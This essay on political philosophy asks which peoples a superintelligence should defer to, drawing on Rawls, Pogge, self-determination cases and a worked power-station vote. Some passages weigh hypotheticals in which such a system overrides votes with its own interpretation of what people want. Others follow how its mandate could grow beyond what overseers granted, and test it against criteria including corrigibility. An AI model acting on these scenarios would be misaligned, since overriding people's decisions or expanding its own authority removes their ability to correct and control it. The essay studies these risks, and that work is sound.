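John Rawls put peoples at the centre of a theory of international justice in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). In his earlier theory of justice within one society, representatives of its members choose principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether the person they represent is rich or poor, talented or not. For relations between societies, the representatives act for peoples and do not know the size, wealth or strength of the people they represent. Rawls thought they would choose principles such as equality among peoples, non-intervention, respect for human rights and a duty to help societies that lack the means for decent government.

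Rawls rejected putting persons from all over the world behind one veil of ignorance because he thought the result would require every society to become liberal. He wanted liberal peoples to tolerate "decent" nonliberal ones, such as Kazanistan, an imaginary Muslim country where only Muslims can hold the highest offices but people can practice other religions freely and the government consults every group. A superintelligence that followed Rawls would leave Kazanistan's constitution alone even if most of humanity, on reflection, would reject it. It would also give Tuvalu, with 10,000 people, the same standing as India, with 1.4 billion.

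Very little published work applies Rawls's law of peoples directly to AI deference. Researchers have mostly borrowed from his account of justice between persons. In a 2023 experiment, Laura Weidinger and colleagues asked people to choose a principle for how an AI assistant should help members of a group. Participants who did not know their position in the group chose to help the worst-off member more often than those who did. All of them were choosing for themselves rather than for a people. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment (2024)* also draws on Rawls when it proposes aligning AI with principles that suitably placed rational actors would agree on. A people could perhaps be one of those actors, though it would need someone to speak for it.

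Rawls's theory also helps small peoples less than it first appears to. The peoples in it already have their own governments, so they are mostly the populations of existing states. The Crees and the Sámi would count as groups inside Canada and Finland, with no representative behind the veil of ignorance. A superintelligence that used his theory without changes would adopt the territorial definition of a people.

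### Beitz, Pogge and the case for persons

Charles Beitz argued in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979) that the veil of ignorance should cover everyone in the world as individuals. He thought a state's independence deserved respect only if its institutions were just or likely to become so. On his view, colonial rule was wrong because it treated the inhabitants unjustly, and self-determination was valuable as a way to end that injustice.

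Thomas Pogge criticized an early version of Rawls's theory in *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples* (1994). He thought it odd to make peoples the basic units of a theory of justice, because nobody has a clear test for what a people is, people's identities often cross borders, and many borders result from violence. The legal cases support him on all three points.

Rawls and his cosmopolitan critics disagreed most sharply about responsibility. Rawls imagined two equally rich countries. One industrialises and saves, while the other prefers a slower, pastoral life. Decades later the first is twice as rich, and Rawls thought it would be wrong to tax it for the benefit of the second, since each people had made its own choice. Cosmopolitans reply that the second country's children did not make that choice and should not be poor because of what their grandparents preferred. Many younger Nauruans could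 make the same argument about their country's lost trust fund.

Defenders of Rawls can answer that a choice means little if someone always cancels its consequences. A superintelligence that compensated every descendant for a people's mistakes would leave that people with few real decisions. This argument is persuasive for moderate differences in wealth, but much less so when a people's choices leave children hungry, and Rawls himself supported aid in such cases.

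In *Cosmopolitanism and Sovereignty* (1992), Pogge suggested a way to put persons first without giving all power to a world majority. He wanted to divide authority among towns, provinces, states and larger bodies, so that people would be citizens of several units and no unit would dominate. A Cree hunter could then decide with other Crees about hunting, with other Quebecers about hospitals and with other Canadians about money. This would give small peoples much of what they ask for. It does not fully settle who should decide about the dam, because the dam affects the valley, the province and the country, and each can claim that the decision belongs at its own level.

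### What peoples do to their dissenters

Groups can harm their own members, and a powerful outsider that defers to a group can make the harm worse. The committee that heard Sandra Lovelace's complaint intervened because a membership rule had shut her out of her community. In another Canadian case, a Manitoba colony of Hutterites, Christians who own everything in common, expelled several men who had joined another church. The men asked for a share of the property they had spent years working for. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada held that they were not entitled to any of it.

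The political theorist Chandran Kukathas has argued that groups may live as they like if members are free to leave. That freedom is a weak safeguard on its own. A Hutterite man with no money and a family still in the colony can legally leave, but he may not be able to in practice. A superintelligence that deferred to the colony would at least need to make sure members could actually leave, perhaps by giving them somewhere to live.

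Those who favor peoples as the unit can reply that counting persons also creates dissenters, such as the 20 per cent in Yudkowsky's example. Margalit and Raz also made the right to self-determination conditional on respecting other people's basic interests, and Rawls required peoples to respect human rights. An AI could therefore defer to a people without deferring to everything its leaders do.

One advantage of coherent extrapolated volition is that a superintelligence could notice that a woman wanted to leave even if she was afraid to say so, whereas a government or an AI company usually hears from a people's leaders. But the same ability would let it set aside what people said. Yudkowsky warned humans against doing this to their friends, and thought that if a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He did not think a superintelligence needed exactly the same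 rule.

Suppose such a system had predicted in 1995 that most Crees, after ten more years of thought, would prefer to live in an independent Quebec. It might have treated their 96 per cent vote against leaving Canada as a mistake about their own wishes. Margalit and Raz could have accepted the prediction and still said that the decision belonged to the Crees.

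## What the cases share and what a superintelligence could take from them

A superintelligence built to defer to peoples as well as individuals would have little theory to guide it but could learn from about a century of practice. The table compares nine disputes, in which "outsiders" includes the state that the group lives in.

| Dispute | Who named the people | By what test | Who could vote | Options open | What outsiders owed |
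|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Åland | League rapporteurs, who called the islanders a fraction of a people | Border of 1809; how Finland had treated them | Islanders, in votes Finland did not recognise | Autonomy, or a plebiscite if Finland refused guarantees | A League guarantee of the autonomy |
| Chagos | The UN and its Court | The colony's boundary before 1965 | Nobody | None for the islanders | Help to complete decolonisation |
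| Quebec | Nobody; the judges left it open | None | Quebec's voters | Sovereignty or Canada | Negotiation after a clear Yes |
| Jura | Bern's voters, through the rules of 1970 | District and commune boundaries | Local voters, in three rounds | A new canton or Bern | Respect for each result |
| Sámi in Finland | Finland's parliament, on terms the Sámi Parliament approved | Self-identification plus family language or a parent's place on the roll | People on the roll | Members of a mostly advisory assembly | Negotiation, without a veto |
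| New Caledonia | France and local leaders | Birth, residence or customary status | People with lasting ties | Independence or France, up to three times | Referendums and yearly UN review |
| Estonia's Germans | The state set the rules and members enrolled | Free declaration | Adults on the register | A cultural council or none | Continued school funding |
| East Timor | The UN | The colonial border | People born there, their children, and spouses of either | Autonomy, or separation if they refused it | No recognition of the annexation |
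| Tuvalu | Nobody disputes it | Citizenship of an existing state | Citizens, for parliament only | Staying, or moving household by household | Cooperation on sea-level rise |

### Patterns and exceptions

In almost every case, outsiders helped decide who belonged to the group or what it could choose. Estonia's Germans came close to deciding for themselves, because their register was based on how people identified themselves, but parliament had decided which groups could have a register.

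In general, the more a group could gain, the less people's own declarations that they belonged to it counted. Estonia could rely on declarations because a German council mainly ran schools for its members and taxed them. Organisers of votes that could create a new state or canton relied on old boundaries or on conditions about birth and residence. Finland is an exception, because it asks for evidence of a family's language before a person may vote for the Sámi assembly, which mostly advises. The requirement is understandable, since a few thousand extra voters could take over the only national assembly the Sámi have there.

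Klabbers (2019) argues that the right of self-determination mostly helps peoples who could get what they want without it and peoples who have nothing else left to try. This fits the Jura, where Bern had agreed to the votes, and East Timor, where nothing short of a vote was likely to end the conflict. It also fits Quebec, which has many other options and no right to leave on its own. But the Sahrawis have had almost no other option for fifty years and still have not had a vote. A people also seems to need a powerful government that wants the same result.

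Even a people that wins its legal case can remain dependent on others. The United States withdrew its support for the Chagos treaty amid disputes with Britain over Greenland and over the use of Diego Garcia against Iran, neither of which concerned Mauritius. allAfrica's *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* argues that Mauritius had given up its leverage by repeatedly promising that the American base could stay.

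Votes settled the most when everyone knew the consequences beforehand, as in East Timor in 1999. But people can still disagree about what a clear result means. When a quarter of Alberta's voters supported starting the process of separation, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that only a smaller "hard core" might want to leave, as KJZZ reports, while the separatist leader Keith Wilson said that at least a quarter of Albertans wanted better treatment for the province. Both could be right, and a superintelligence could probably find out what those voters meant. It would then have to choose between acting on their votes and acting on its interpretation of them.

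### One power station and five majorities

Suppose a superintelligence could build a power station in the sea off one territory of a state, and asks whether it should. The state has 1,000,000 people, of whom 200,000 live in the territory. Of these, 120,000 were born there and 80,000 moved there. Those born there include 50,000 Indigenous people, 5,000 of whom belong to a community on the coast nearest the site. For simplicity, everyone votes.

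Forty per cent of the locally born are in favour, as are 85 per cent of the arrivals and 70 per cent of the 800,000 people in the rest of the state. The total in favour is therefore 48,000 + 68,000 + 560,000 = 676,000.

| Unit | People | In favour | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 1,000,000 | 676,000 | 67.6% | Build |
| Territory | 200,000 | 116,000 | 58% | Build |
| Locally born | 120,000 | 48,000 | 40% | Do not build |
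| Indigenous people | 50,000 | 10,000 | 20% | Do not build |
| Coastal community | 5,000 | 3,500 | 70% | Build |

The result changes twice as the unit gets smaller, although nobody changes their mind. Persuading people would also make little difference. Even if every Indigenous person opposed the station, support would still be 66.6 per cent in the state and 53 per cent in the territory.

The "locally born" result is also less independent than it looks. Without the Indigenous people, the locally born are 54 per cent in favour, so a roll based on birth blocks the station only because it gives the Indigenous vote more weight. A residence rule could reverse that result. If *n* of the arrivals qualify and they think like the rest, the station wins when

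(48,000 + 0.85*n*) / (120,000 + *n*) > 0.5

which happens once *n* exceeds about 34,300. Whoever sets the waiting period can therefore decide the matter by admitting more or fewer than 43 per cent of the arrivals.

The rules from the nine disputes don't all point the same way:

- **Quebec.** Both of the majorities that the Canadian judges recognised, the territory's and the whole state's, are in favour, so the station goes ahead.
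- **The UN list.** If the territory counts as a colony under resolution 1541, the UN General Assembly's *Principles which should guide Members* (1960), the other 800,000 people lose their say over its resources, but the territory still votes in favour by 58 per cent.
- **New Caledonia.** If the state had encouraged the arrivals to move there, the territory would have a good case for a restricted electorate, which would reject the station. But the UN Human Rights Committee accepted such a roll only for votes in a self-determination process, and a vote on a power station is not obviously one.
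- **Indigenous consent.** If the station would ruin fishing grounds that the Indigenous people depend on, there is a strong presumption against building it without their agreement. If it would have little effect on them, most governments would say that consultation is enough.

The coastal community is the hardest part. In the Jura, a dissenting commune could join the other canton, but a power station has to be built for everyone or no one. If the Indigenous people hold the sea in common, 5,000 of them cannot consent for all 50,000. If the community has its own waters by custom and the damage would stay within them, its 70 per cent majority should probably decide.

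These rules replace the question of which group is the real people with more manageable questions about why the arrivals came, how far the damage would spread and who holds the water. A superintelligence could be very good at answering these, though the people concerned may dispute the custom. The rules still do not select a unit by themselves, and evidence cannot show how much weight each answer deserves.

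### More options than a state has

A government that gives land to one people usually takes it from another. A superintelligence might avoid many of these conflicts. Most of the 676,000 supporters presumably want cheap electricity and do not care about this site. If a superintelligence could produce the same power elsewhere at the same cost, it would not need to decide whose vote counts. This won't always work, because some places are irreplaceable, as the lake was for the Endorois.

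A system with many options also chooses which ones to put to a vote. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer expects a superintelligence to have options that humans could not have imagined and that fit human concepts badly. He illustrates this by imagining that ants had been able to align humans with the ants' interests. Under the General Assembly's principles, a people that votes to integrate with another state must act "with full knowledge of the change in their status". Voters may be unable to meet that standard for an option they barely understand.

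The same principles suggest a partial remedy. A territory that chooses free association keeps the freedom to change its status later. A people could likewise keep the right to withdraw from any arrangement with a superintelligence. Withdrawal would work for a power station, which engineers can dismantle, but much less well for a change in how a generation of children grows up.

### Unequal power

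States respect one another's borders partly because each wants the others to respect its own. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume argued that justice depends on rough equality of power, and on goods being neither extremely scarce nor extremely abundant. He imagined rational creatures so weak that they could never resist humans or make humans feel the effects of their resentment. He thought humans should treat them gently but would owe them no justice, and that "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions."

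Next to a superintelligence, humans could be like the weaker creatures Hume describes. If he is right, even a kind system would owe the people who object to the power station only gentle treatment. International law has rejected this view since 1960, when resolution 1514 gave peoples a right to self-determination regardless of their strength. Still, Hume has a point about why the powerful comply. Colonies could make foreign rule hard to sustain, and once independent they could outvote their former rulers at the UN. Tuvalu also depends on that majority, but no majority of states could count on restraining a superintelligence.

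*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that people are unfree whenever someone has the power to interfere arbitrarily in their choices, even if that power is never used. A pet with a kind owner still depends on the owner's mood. On this view, deference can't give a people self-determination, because a system can defer to them only if it has the power to override them. Sparrow concludes that anyone who takes the risk of superintelligence seriously has strong reason to halt the research that might produce it.

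Few people would say that small states lack self-determination just because larger neighbours could overrun them. But a small state can look for allies, and a large one has to worry about its other neighbours. If a single superintelligence served every government, a people it refused to recognise would have nobody else to ask. East Timor's legal claim survived because Portugal and the UN disagreed with Indonesia and Australia.

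### The colonial analogy

E-International Relations' *The Silicon Conquistadors* quotes a 2024 book by Henry Kissinger and others that compares AI to the conquistadors arriving on "our proverbial shores". The comparison captures how far a small advantage in knowledge and organisation can go. But people can decide what to train an AI system to do, or whether to build it at all, and the peoples of Mexico had no such control over Hernán Cortés. The conquistadors also came for gold, land and labour. A system built to defer might not want these for itself, though it might still gather resources because they help with almost any task.

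A well-meaning colonial official is the better comparison for a superintelligence that sincerely tries to help. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025), which criticises the spread of European-style AI regulation, recalls how respectable thinkers justified empire. The sixteenth-century theologian Francisco de Vitoria argued that Spain could lawfully coerce Indigenous peoples who resisted free trade or refused Christian preaching. John Stuart Mill, who worked for the East India Company for 35 years, wrote in 1859 that "barbarous" peoples had no rights as a nation.

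Mill thought some colonized peoples were not yet capable of governing themselves well. Resolution 1514 rules out this excuse for delaying independence. A superintelligence could also claim that humans govern themselves badly, and it would have better evidence. The resolution's rule may carry over to AI better than any other in the law of self-determination, because it does not depend on the ruler being wrong about its own abilities.

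Colonial rule also changed the peoples it governed. British administration helped make the English speakers of Southern Cameroons a people within a few decades. A superintelligence that ran schools, news and translation could do this much faster, perhaps unintentionally. Suppose its history lessons led the coastal community to see itself as a separate people. If the system then deferred to that new identity, support in the relevant vote on the power station could rise from 20 to 70 per cent without anyone changing their opinion of the station.

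### Checks that fail together

Deciding which groups count is an exercise of authority, even if the system then does whatever they say. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, proposes six tests for giving an AI system authority:

- legitimacy: people can understand and accept its reasons
- accountability: it must explain itself and face consequences
- corrigibility: humans can correct it or shut it down
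- non-domination: people can effectively contest its decisions
- subsidiarity: it acts only where lower levels of government cannot cope
- resilience: its failure does not bring down everything else

Rost imagines a superintelligence with a limited mandate that humans must periodically renew and can suspend, and assumes that the system at least tries to do its job. Because of its superior ability, it still fails four of the six tests, namely legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience. Rost thinks better institutions might fix the failures of subsidiarity and resilience, but that those of legitimacy and non-domination need new political theory.

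With a superintelligence, the tests of legitimacy, accountability and non-domination also tend to fail together, because all three depend on whether humans can evaluate what it does. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still question its governor and appoint another. Peoples would also lose the protection of having separate sources of facts. If Indonesia, Portugal and the UN had all relied on one system for their facts about East Timor, a single mistake could have misled all three.

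Rost's discussion of subsidiarity is the most relevant to peoples. He distinguishes the claim that local government works better from the claim that people have reason to govern themselves even when it works worse. A superintelligence could outperform local governments almost everywhere, so only the second claim would protect local choice. The system's mandate could still grow if legislatures kept handing it tasks because it performs well, if a crisis pushed it beyond its limits, or if the boundaries between tasks proved too vague to enforce. A Sámi assembly might willingly let the system plan reindeer grazing, then mining, then schools, and end up with little left to decide.

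A right to object may not stop this. In the European Union, national parliaments with a third of the allocated votes can force the Commission to review a draft law that they think belongs at national level, but the Commission can keep the draft. Parliaments first reached that threshold in 2012, over a proposal on the right to collective action such as strikes. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said it did so for lack of political support, not because it accepted the objection.

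Rost admits that a system that exceeds human understanding may seem bound to fail tests taken from democratic theory. He answers that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests, and that central banks largely pass the test of accountability. That is a fair reply, although a people that valued wise rule more than participation might reject the tests themselves.

The analysis also assumes a single superintelligence. If there were several, the Indigenous people in the example could ask a second one to check what the first said about the fish. This would help only if the systems were independent, because two systems that one company trained on similar data might make the same mistake.

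### Groups formed to gain standing

If recognition brings a right to refuse, people will organise to get recognised. Of the 80,000 arrivals, 12,000 oppose the station. Some of them might share a home region and a dialect, and an AI system could help them write a history, revive old customs and present themselves as a people within months. In Hungary, some public money and a little local influence were enough to start "ethnobusiness".

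A minimum size would not help much. Estonia's threshold of 3,000 would admit the coastal community, and even the 3,500 people in it who support the station. A cut-off date would work better, because a group that already acted as a people before anyone proposed the station can't have formed to block it. But a permanent date would also shut out new peoples with honest claims. Setting the date separately for each decision would be fairer.

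A superintelligence might also detect insincere claims by studying what the claimants really thought. Its inquiries could be more accurate than those the Permanent Court forbade in Upper Silesia, but people would still have to let an authority inspect their minds before exercising a right.

### Peoples for some decisions only

The incentive to invent a people would shrink if recognition brought only powers connected to the group's claim. A group that shares a language could control its schools without gaining any say over the sea. A superintelligence could then treat different decisions differently:

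- It could count persons equally on matters such as electricity prices, or how a chatbot should answer questions.
- It could let a register of members decide about schools and culture, and let anyone leave the register.
- It could let a people that depends on a place refuse serious damage to it.
- It could let each people decide whether it wants the system's help in governing itself, by a vote whose rules the parties had agreed beforehand.
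- It could refuse to let any group, however clearly a people, impose serious dangers on others, for example by releasing a pathogen.

In the example, the whole state could decide how much electricity it needs and what it will pay, while the Indigenous people decide whether the station may damage their waters. If they refuse, the state would have to pay for another site. That might raise everyone's bills slightly, which seems reasonable if it avoids destroying a fishery against its owners' will.

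However, the dispute then shifts to what kind of decision it is. If the power station is classed as a matter of energy supply, the state's 67.6 per cent approval decides it, but if it is classed as a matter of Indigenous waters, the 80 per cent rejection among the Indigenous people prevails. Whoever classifies the station can therefore choose the result, as can whoever draws up a voter roll.

People trusted the Jura procedure more than they might have because Bern adopted the rules four years before the first vote, when nobody could be sure how every commune would vote. A superintelligence that could predict every vote would know what result any set of rules would produce. Humans should therefore write the classification rules without asking the system how each version would turn out.
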